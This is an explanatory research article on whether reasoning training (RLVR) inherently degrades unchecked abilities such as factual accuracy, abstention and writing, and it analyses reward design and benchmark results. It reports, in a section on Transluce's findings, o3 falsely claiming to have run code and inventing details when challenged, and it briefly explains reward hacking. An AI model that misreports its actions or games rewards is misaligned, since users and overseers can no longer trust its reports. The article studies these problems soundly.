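# Are the losses in unverifiable skills after reasoning training inherent or transitional?

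## What does reasoning training reward, and what would "inherent" mean?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers make one by putting an ordinary language model through reasoning training, in which the model attempts many problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and a computer program marks the results. The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has brought large gains on the kinds of problem it uses. Some early reasoning models also got worse at things the marking did not cover, such as stating facts correctly or saying that they did not know. For example, OpenAI's o3 made more false claims about people than the model before it. Several later models make far fewer factual errors. The early losses may still be inherent, meaning that this kind of training always makes a model worse in some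 areas where answers are hard to check, or they may be transitional, meaning that early training methods left out things that later ones restored.

The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "inherent", which can mean at least three different claims. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the training rewards.

### Prediction, imitation and preference

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but teaches it very little about how to respond to a question. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a freshly pretrained model that replies to a quiz question with more quiz questions, because such questions tend to come in lists in its training text.

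Everything that happens afterwards is called post-training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set a widely copied pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number that is higher for responses people would probably prefer. Finally, GPT-3 generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring responses more likely.

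Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the goal of that last step as follows:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, have moved from those of a reference copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

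The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human taste. A language model trained against it for long enough will find responses that score well but that people dislike. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. People's tastes also differ. The contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

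### A program as the judge

RLVR keeps most of this arrangement and changes the judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, introduced the name. It replaced the reward model with a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer and pays a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing if it is not. Yin and colleagues give the simplest version:

$$r_{\mathrm{ver}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ matches the reference answer to } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

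For math problems, the verifier compares the model's final answer with the known one. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests.

A reward model needs many human comparisons but no answer key. It scores the whole response, so it can score both poems and proofs, though the scores may not be reliable. A verifier needs problems with known answers and checks only the result. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 even if the reasoning before it rambles, switches languages halfway or contains falsehoods.

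Developers accept this narrowness because the signal is cheap and hard to game. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) puts the cost of marking one attempt at fractions of a cent and the computing time at milliseconds. It contrasts this with the slow and expensive human annotators or large judge models used where no exact check exists. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek put through RLVR straight after pretraining. The company ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million marked attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training rewarded only correct answers and putting the working and the answer in the required format.

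A score of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the algorithm what to change, since a correct answer means more on a hard question than on an easy one. R1-Zero's training handled this with a technique from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group. The result is the group-relative advantage:

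$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four responses when asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The first reaches 5,050 and explains the method well. The second flatly states that the sum is 5,000. The third says that it is not sure. The fourth also reaches 5,050, but wrongly credits Isaac Newton with discovering the method as a schoolboy, a story told about Gauss. The verifier returns 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two responses with the right sum get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

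The algorithm then applies each response's advantage to every token in it, within a cap on how far one step can go. Training therefore reinforces the remark about Newton as much as the arithmetic beside it, and discourages the admission of doubt as much as the confident mistake. If all four responses had been correct, every advantage would have been zero. Verma points out that the model learns nothing from a group whose responses all score the same.

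This blindness comes from the verifier, not from the group comparison, which *DeepSeekMath* originally used with a reward model. The KL penalty is the only part of the RLVR objective that protects other abilities, because it penalizes any change in the model's outputs, wanted or unwanted. The *Tulu 3* experiments partly support this, since runs that moved further from the starting model usually ended with lower average scores across the full set of tests. Developers differ considerably in how strongly they apply this penalty. DeepSeek set $\beta$ at 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, while Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in their experiments.

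### Unchecked and uncheckable abilities

Researchers usually divide tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines a task as verifiable if there is a definitive ground truth to compare an answer with, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. This distinction works for tasks but less well for the complaints about early reasoning models, because some of the abilities that got worse were testable but the reward did not measure them.

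An ability is unchecked here if a test for it exists but a given training reward left it out, and uncheckable if there is no agreed procedure for judging it. Factual accuracy was unchecked in R1-Zero's training. A program can compare a date of birth with a reference as easily as it can compare a sum, but DeepSeek's rule-based rewards covered only mathematics, code and logic. Abstention, meaning declining to answer or admitting not to know, was also unchecked. A developer could write a scoring rule that gives "I don't know" a mark somewhere between right and wrong, but a plain 1-or-0 verifier has no intermediate mark.

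Literary quality and good judgement are the standard uncheckable cases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward design, adds ethical deliberation and commonsense reasoning, on the grounds that neither has a ground-truth answer for a machine to check against. (Commonsense seems the more doubtful entry of the two, since plenty of commonsense questions have answers that nobody disputes.)

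Instruction following is partly verifiable. A program can count words or confirm that a required phrase appears, and prompts with such constraints made up half of the roughly 30,000 in *Tulu 3*'s RLVR training set. RLVR therefore included part of instruction following from the start. But a reader has to judge whether a response does what the user meant by a vaguely worded request.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) draws the line more formally. Sometimes a question does not settle the answer on its own but does with further information, such as a reference work for a question of fact. The paper compares this information to a certificate in complexity theory, which is extra data that makes a solution quick to check even when it was very hard to find. In other cases, people still disagree when they have all the information. On this account, only that disagreement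 makes a task uncheckable, because a task that lacks information can be checked once someone supplies it.

The border between verifiable and unverifiable abilities moves whenever someone builds a new checker. Word limits and required phrases became trainable because researchers wrote a small verification function for each type of constraint. General-Reasoner, a project that Yin and colleagues use for comparison, turned knowledge from many subjects into questions with reference answers and trained a small model to compare answers with them. *DeepSeek-R1* lists poor structured output and the lack of tool use among its model's weaknesses, and predicts that the next version will fix both because a training environment for them is not hard to build. Slow checks can also keep an ability out of training for a while. Software engineering has tests, but they take so long to run that DeepSeek did little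 reinforcement learning on it, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model. Work on rubric rewards, in which a judge model marks a response against written criteria, aims to extend training to abilities that lack such checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists several such efforts.

A verifier can also measure the wrong thing. In one run that Verma reports, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. So training against a verifier for some ability does not guarantee that the ability will improve.

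### Three claims in one word

The mildest version of the view that these losses are inherent is the neglect claim, which holds that a reward that ignores an ability puts no pressure on it. In the example above, the false remark about Newton became more likely because it appeared alongside a correct sum. Over thousands of questions, such remarks should appear about equally often in right and wrong answers, so the effects should roughly cancel and the model's accuracy about history should drift in no particular direction. The claim doesn't fit abstention as well, because a 1-or-0 verifier marks "I don't know" as a failure. Whenever another answer in the group is right, training pushes the model away from abstaining, which is the wrong direction.

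Steady movement in one direction, across different models and with no other reward to account for it, would count against the neglect claim. There is a hint of this in DeepSeek's figures. R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was trained in several stages, and during one stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%. But one run is weak evidence, and this training may only have recovered what the previous stage had suppressed. That stage had trained the model to imitate a small set of worked examples, and R1-Zero, which skipped it, scored 30.3%.

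The damage claim is the stronger claim that RLVR harms an ability even when the training also rewards it. Poor scores from a model whose only post-training was RLVR cannot establish this. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons. R1, which was also trained with general-purpose data and preference rewards, won 87.6%. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 scored 83.3%. But both models started from the same pretrained base, and DeepSeek's comparison of the stages doesn't include scores for that base, so R1-Zero may never have had the abilities it seems to have lost.

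A proper test would start from one base model, reward the ability in question in every run, and vary only the amount of RLVR on mathematics and code. If the ability ended up equally strong with and without RLVR, the damage claim would be wrong for that ability. If a gap remained however the developers mixed the rewards, and grew with more RLVR, the claim would look right. An older case favours the optimists. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension and translation from French, among other things, which they called an "alignment tax". Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning removed most of the loss without making the contractors like the responses any less. Because this was preference training, the case shows only that a loss can seem inherent to a method but turn out to depend on how the method is applied.

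The missing-reward claim is that no reward for the ability can be good enough to train on at scale. It applies fully to prose and judgement, but hardly to factual accuracy, where references exist. *DeepSeek-R1* contains some of the best early evidence for it. DeepSeek kept reward models out of the reasoning part of its training because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in long runs. It had no alternative for general requests, but it used reward models only in the final 400 steps of R1's last stage because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking. By comparison, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with a verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* says that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks "remains an open challenge". It also expresses hope for a robust reward model in future, so DeepSeek did not claim that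 the problem was insoluble.

A single reward for prose would refute this last claim if readers who didn't know which version they were reading kept preferring later versions of the model through thousands of steps of training. One failed reward wouldn't prove the claim, because the next design might work. But if scores rose while readers' opinions fell in enough attempts, the claim would be hard to reject.

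The view that the losses are transitional contradicts the damage claim and the missing-reward claim, but it is compatible with neglect. For example, someone holds this view if they think early reasoning models made things up because nobody rewarded them for accuracy, and that rewarding accuracy fixes the problem. The answer may also differ between abilities. A model's honesty about gaps in its knowledge could recover fully under a better scoring rule, while its prose stayed flat because there was no rule for scoring it.

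## What got worse in the first reasoning models?

The best-known regression appears in the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI (2025) published in April for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested them and an older model, o1, on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people. The hallucination rate was 0.16 for o1, 0.33 for o3 and 0.48 for the smaller o4-mini. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, with an accuracy of 0.59, compared with 0.47 for o1 and 0.36 for o4-mini.

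### More answers, both right and wrong

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and so produces more true claims as well as more false ones. The published figures allow a rough test of this. OpenAI did not state the denominator of its hallucination rate, but if accuracy and the hallucination rate are both shares of all the questions, the remainder is the share the model left unanswered. The table shows this share for several OpenAI models, using results from three system cards.

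| Model | System card | Correct | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | Dec 2024 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| o1, later version | Apr 2025 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini (not a reasoning model) | Jan 2025 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

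On this reading, o3 answered 29 more questions in every hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A model that knew at least as much as o1 but rarely declined to answer would produce roughly these results. The share of answers that were wrong also rose, from about 25% to 36%, but this could be because the questions o1 skipped were the hard ones. If the hallucination rate is instead a share of attempted answers, errors per answer doubled, while the share of unanswered questions still fell from about 44% to 12%. OpenAI's remark therefore fits these results, but it doesn't explain why o3 so rarely declined to answer.

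The comparison between o1 and o3 also can't show what reasoning training does to an ordinary model, because o1 was already a reasoning model. The useful baseline is GPT-4o, an ordinary model. OpenAI (2024) reported that o1 hallucinated less than GPT-4o on PersonQA. On the same test, o3 later hallucinated about as often as GPT-4o.

The small models show a similar swing. OpenAI said o4-mini's poor result was expected, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. But three months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had reported a hallucination rate of only 14.8% for o3-mini, another small reasoning model, which apparently left almost two-thirds of the questions unanswered. Size alone can't explain the difference between that rate and o4-mini's 48%. The share of questions o1 left unanswered also changed, rising from 25% to 37% between the two system cards. OpenAI says this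 can happen because it tests the latest version of each released model. It seems fairly easy to make a model answer more or less often.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of alarmed headlines. PersonQA was the only hallucination test in the system card he quoted, but a later version adds SimpleQA, on which the hallucination rate was 0.44 for o1 and 0.51 for o3. GPT-4o's rate in December had been 0.61. These tests mostly measure what a model can recall unaided. With web search, GPT-4o answers 90% of SimpleQA correctly, according to TechSpot.

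A blog post, *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, argues that reasoning is probably not the cause. It cites a public leaderboard on which nearly all OpenAI models, including the non-reasoning GPT-4o, hallucinated more and declined to answer less often than the latest models from Google and Anthropic. This suggests that something in OpenAI's methods was the cause, but the companies' models differ in too many ways for the leaderboard to show what it was.

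### Actions that never happened

PersonQA measures false statements about the world. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that o3 also made false statements about its own actions. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) describes conversations in which o3 claimed to have run Python code although it had no tool for running code. In one, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, o3 often made up more details to defend them. Transluce found this behaviour more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

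Transluce suggested that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct outcomes may amplify a tendency to fabricate that ordinary post-training usually suppresses. It also suggested a cause specific to OpenAI's reasoning models, which did not keep their hidden reasoning from one turn of a conversation to the next. When a user asked how o3 had found a number, the record of how it had done so was gone. Transluce had no access to the training and offered both explanations as hypotheses. The second would be a product design flaw that a developer could fix without changing the reward.

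### Questions that have no answer

The o3 results suggest that abstention declined more than knowledge did. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention directly, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, along with others that it should. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

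The benchmark covers six kinds of problem:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise, such as leopards having wings;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information lacks a necessary detail, like the dog's weight;
- the user's meaning is unclear.

The team also made unanswerable versions of well-known math and science tests by deleting the information that came before the final question. An ordinary language model judged whether each response abstained. Abstaining could mean saying "I don't know", asking for clarification or pointing out the flaw in the question. The judge's labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

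Reasoning fine-tuning cut abstention recall by an average of 24 percentage points across two pairs of models. Recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model from Meta, to 0.46 for a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. It fell from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5 32B. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects in which the reasoning models had specialised.

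Both of these reasoning models learned by imitating worked reasoning from a stronger model, not through RLVR. The study's best evidence on RLVR comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Preference training raised abstention recall from 0.57 to 0.67 in the 70-billion-parameter version and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the 8-billion one. RLVR then lowered it to 0.66 and 0.51, respectively. A drop is what one would expect from a reward that counts abstention as failure, but these drops are very small given how often the judge was wrong. Tülu 3's RLVR was also modest in scale and did not teach the model to think at length, so heavier training might lower recall more. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 0.66, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o.

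The test procedure may have increased the measured losses in the imitation-trained models. Kirichenko and colleagues allowed each of these models about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then inserted a cue to begin the reply, which for s1.1 included the words "Final Answer". Such a cue encourages the model to answer, when the right response might have been to ask for the missing number.

Longer reasoning didn't help s1.1 abstain. As the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of math problems and fell on another. o1's abstention showed no steady trend across settings. On grade-school math problems with key facts removed, o1 abstained at least 95% of the time at every setting, so extensive reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily stop a model from abstaining when a premise is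 missing.

The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. This fits better with models detecting the problem and answering anyway than with Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation, which is that the models cannot reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports that reading, reporting that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain explicitly. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) telling the model when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them much more likely to refuse good questions. This suggests that the ability to abstain had not disappeared altogether.

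OpenAI's o1 models are an earlier case in which abstention got worse and then recovered. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and some of its questions deliberately give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". GPT-4o answered 97% of these ambiguous questions correctly. The first public version of o1, o1-preview, scored only 63% in September 2024, and OpenAI noted that it was much less likely to choose "unknown". The full o1 scored 96% that December. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed, but it still trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the loss was not an unavoidable result of that method.

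### Different training, different results

By early 2025, the public evidence on factual accuracy was contradictory. DeepSeek reported a gain on SimpleQA for R1, while OpenAI reported more hallucination for o3. To explain the difference, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, grouped released reasoning models by training method. They compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of general-knowledge questions. Some developers had first trained a model to imitate long worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, while others had used only one of these steps.

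The table gives a selection of the results. Each cell shows the accuracy of the ordinary model and then that of the reasoning model.

| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Imitation, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
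| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning improved on both tests, mostly by a little. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone mostly got worse, and two of them collapsed on TriviaQA. The five trained by imitation alone lost 0.4 to 9.6 points on Yao and colleagues' average of the two tests.

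These scores measure accuracy, which is not quite the same as hallucination. A model scores zero on a question whether it invents an answer, admits ignorance or never finishes. In one example from the paper, DeepMath-Zero repeats an invented line of television dialogue until it reaches its length limit. Yao and colleagues found this kind of repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. In another 4.6% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers, compared with 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, the final answer contradicted the reasoning before it. Part of what looks like lost knowledge is therefore a failure to turn reasoning into a usable answer.

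The team also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They did not ask the models how sure they were. Instead they put each TriviaQA question to a model ten times, took the most common answer $a$, and used the share of attempts that gave this answer as the model's confidence:

$$P(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a), \qquad N=10$$

In a well-calibrated model, answers that come up eight times out of ten are right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both training steps, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which learned by imitation. In the models that got worse, repeating an answer had become a less reliable sign that it was right.

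Yao and colleagues go further and argue that these models also lose information about uncertainty from their internal states. Their evidence is weak. They trained a small classifier to predict from those states whether a model would answer correctly, but nine of the ten scores they report for it are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which looks like a mistake in the table.

Training may cause forgetting by overwriting old knowledge as it changes a model's weights (its internal numbers), but the amount of change doesn't predict the loss. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed the most, almost 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, which changed the least. Yet DeepMath-Zero was the one that lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

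The study cannot show that combining imitation with reinforcement learning protects accuracy, because it compared finished models from different developers and trained none of its own, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The models trained with both steps include flagship products, and at least one, R1, also had general-purpose data and preference rewards. Many of the others were research models or distilled versions of larger ones. The baselines also vary, since some reasoning models were compared with a raw pretrained model and others with a fine-tuned assistant. Qwen3-32B was compared with itself, with reasoning mode on and off, which measures the effect of thinking before answering rather than the effect of training.

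R1-Zero, which had reinforcement learning alone, also doesn't fit the pattern well. It scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, higher than the table's scores for both R1 and R1's ordinary counterpart, though DeepSeek ran that test separately. R1-Zero is far larger than the three models that did badly. Perhaps small models suffer more from this kind of training, or perhaps DeepSeek ran the training better.

### Writing

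There was less evidence about uncheckable abilities, but some appeared on the day OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. For OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), human trainers chose between anonymised responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was not suited to every use. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the trainers favoured GPT-4o in personal writing.

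This was an early sign that the gains in mathematics and code did not carry over to prose. It is weaker evidence that prose got worse, because GPT-4o was a finished chat product and OpenAI did not publish a comparison between o1-preview and the model it started from. The voters may have been reacting to damage from reasoning training, or only to the absence of the polish that GPT-4o had received.

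## Why would a reward for correct answers neglect other abilities?

Rewarding only correct answers could hold back a model's other abilities in three ways. The reward may work directly against an ability, as when marking answers only right or wrong discourages a model from admitting ignorance. Training may also weaken an ability by accident, because a model uses the same weights for mathematics as for history or conversation. Or an ability may stay the same while the rewarded ones improve, so that it only looks worse by comparison. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the early reasoning models show possible signs of all three.

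### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing scores $p$ on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none.

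*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that summary, proves that abstaining is never the best choice under any marking scheme that gives each response 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are right. Every question has at least one response that would earn the mark, so some response other than abstaining must have a chance of earning it, and any chance is better than a certain zero.

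The paper is mainly about benchmarks, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest will tend to keep the one that guesses more. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI reports that o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would average −0.51 per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

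The same thing can happen with a single model. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), reports a test in which GPT-5 answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Its average score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a company that judged the change by accuracy would have rejected it.

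RLVR builds this marking scheme into the training itself. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times. Seven responses say "I don't know", and the eighth is a guess that happens to be right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the group-relative advantages are:

$$A_{\text{guess}} = \frac{1-0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0-0.125}{0.331} \approx -0.38$$

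The algorithm makes the lucky guess more likely and all seven abstentions less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a rare success more weight. If four of the eight responses had been right, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +1.

Wrong guesses don't offset the incentive to guess. If a group contains no right answer, the model learns nothing from it, and in any other group the algorithm penalizes a wrong guess no more than an abstention. Abstaining therefore never does better than guessing, and does worse whenever the guess is right. The pressure always favors guessing, though it can be weak, since eight random guesses at a birthday would include the right date only about 2% of the time.

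The gaps in knowledge that a model guesses about arise before RLVR. Kalai and colleagues trace them to pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts, and it may have seen them only once. Under idealized assumptions, they prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later stages of training can teach the model to admit the gap or to fill it with a guess.

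This account of lost abstention depends on two further conditions. First, the model must sometimes abstain on math problems during training, because the algorithm can only discourage responses that the model produces. Second, the habit of always answering must spread from math problems to other kinds of question. A model could learn that math problems in its training set always have answers and stay just as cautious about people's birthdays. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the habit will spread. RLVR barely lowered Tülu 3's abstention recall, and o1 still abstained reliably on math problems with missing facts. The reward does create pressure to answer, but other parts of a developer's training can evidently outweigh it.

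### Changing the score

Kalai and colleagues propose a simple repair, which is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and make errors costly enough that answering pays only above it. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs $t/(1-t)$. The average score for answering is then:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty as 2, evidently by mistake, since its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70% likely loses 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points on average, so it would do better to abstain.

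The new rule makes no difference to the group of eight described above, because that group had no wrong answers to penalize. It has an effect in groups where some guesses are wrong, such as the one in the table, which has one right answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions.

| Response | Number | Reward, right/wrong marking | Advantage | Reward, errors cost 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
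| Right answer | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.26 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 0 | −0.38 | −3 | −1.26 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.63 |

Only a quarter of the guesses in this group were right, well below the 75% threshold. The new rule makes abstaining more likely, and it discourages the three wrong guesses more than it encourages the right one.

The 2026 version of the proposal gives 75% credit for abstaining instead of taking points away for errors. The two schemes differ only in their zero point and scale, which group-relative training cancels out, so they produce the same advantages. Other researchers have already turned the threshold into a training reward, as in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

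Telling a trained model the scoring rule doesn't make it abstain often enough. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated in each prompt how much credit an abstention would earn. The models abstained more as the credit rose. But when the credit was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

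The repair also requires someone to choose a threshold. Users rarely state one, and the right level depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. A more basic restriction is that someone must know the right answer to penalize a wrong one. The repair can therefore remove the incentive to guess at dates, names and sums, but it has no obvious equivalent that would discourage dull prose.

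### Drift in shared weights

A language model uses many of the same weights for mathematics and history, so each training step on math problems also changes weights it uses for other tasks. A reward for correct answers doesn't measure the effect on those tasks, but the changes are more likely to harm them than to help. Earlier training tuned the weights to do many things fairly well, and most arbitrary changes to a well-tuned system make it worse. An ability can therefore decline even if the reward never penalizes it, which the simplest form of the neglect claim doesn't account for.

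The KL penalty helps limit this drift by penalizing the model for moving away from its reference copy. But *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) points out that developers compute the penalty on the task they are currently training. In a run on math problems, it compares the two models' answers to math problems but not their poems or biographies, so it protects those other skills only indirectly, if at all.

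The penalty can also get in the way of learning. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why by splitting the divergence into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(Z_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(Z_\theta)\big) + Z_{\mathrm{ref}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^+_\theta) + (1-Z_{\mathrm{ref}})\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^-_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^-_\theta)$$

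$Z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $Z_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model answer correctly, and Bern is a yes-or-no distribution with that probability. The first part penalizes the model for becoming more accurate. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and training raises this to 80%, that part is about 0.83, even if the model's manner of answering hasn't changed. The other two parts compare the models' correct responses ($\pi^+$) and their incorrect ones ($\pi^-$). The paper proposes to keep only the part about correct responses. This would let accuracy rise freely while preserving the ways the model reaches right answers. It would not help abstention, though, since the verifier counts "I don't know" as incorrect.

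Results from imitation training are another reason to be cautious about relying on such penalties. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested one while fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters. A weak penalty barely reduced forgetting, and a stronger one could slow learning without restoring the old abilities.

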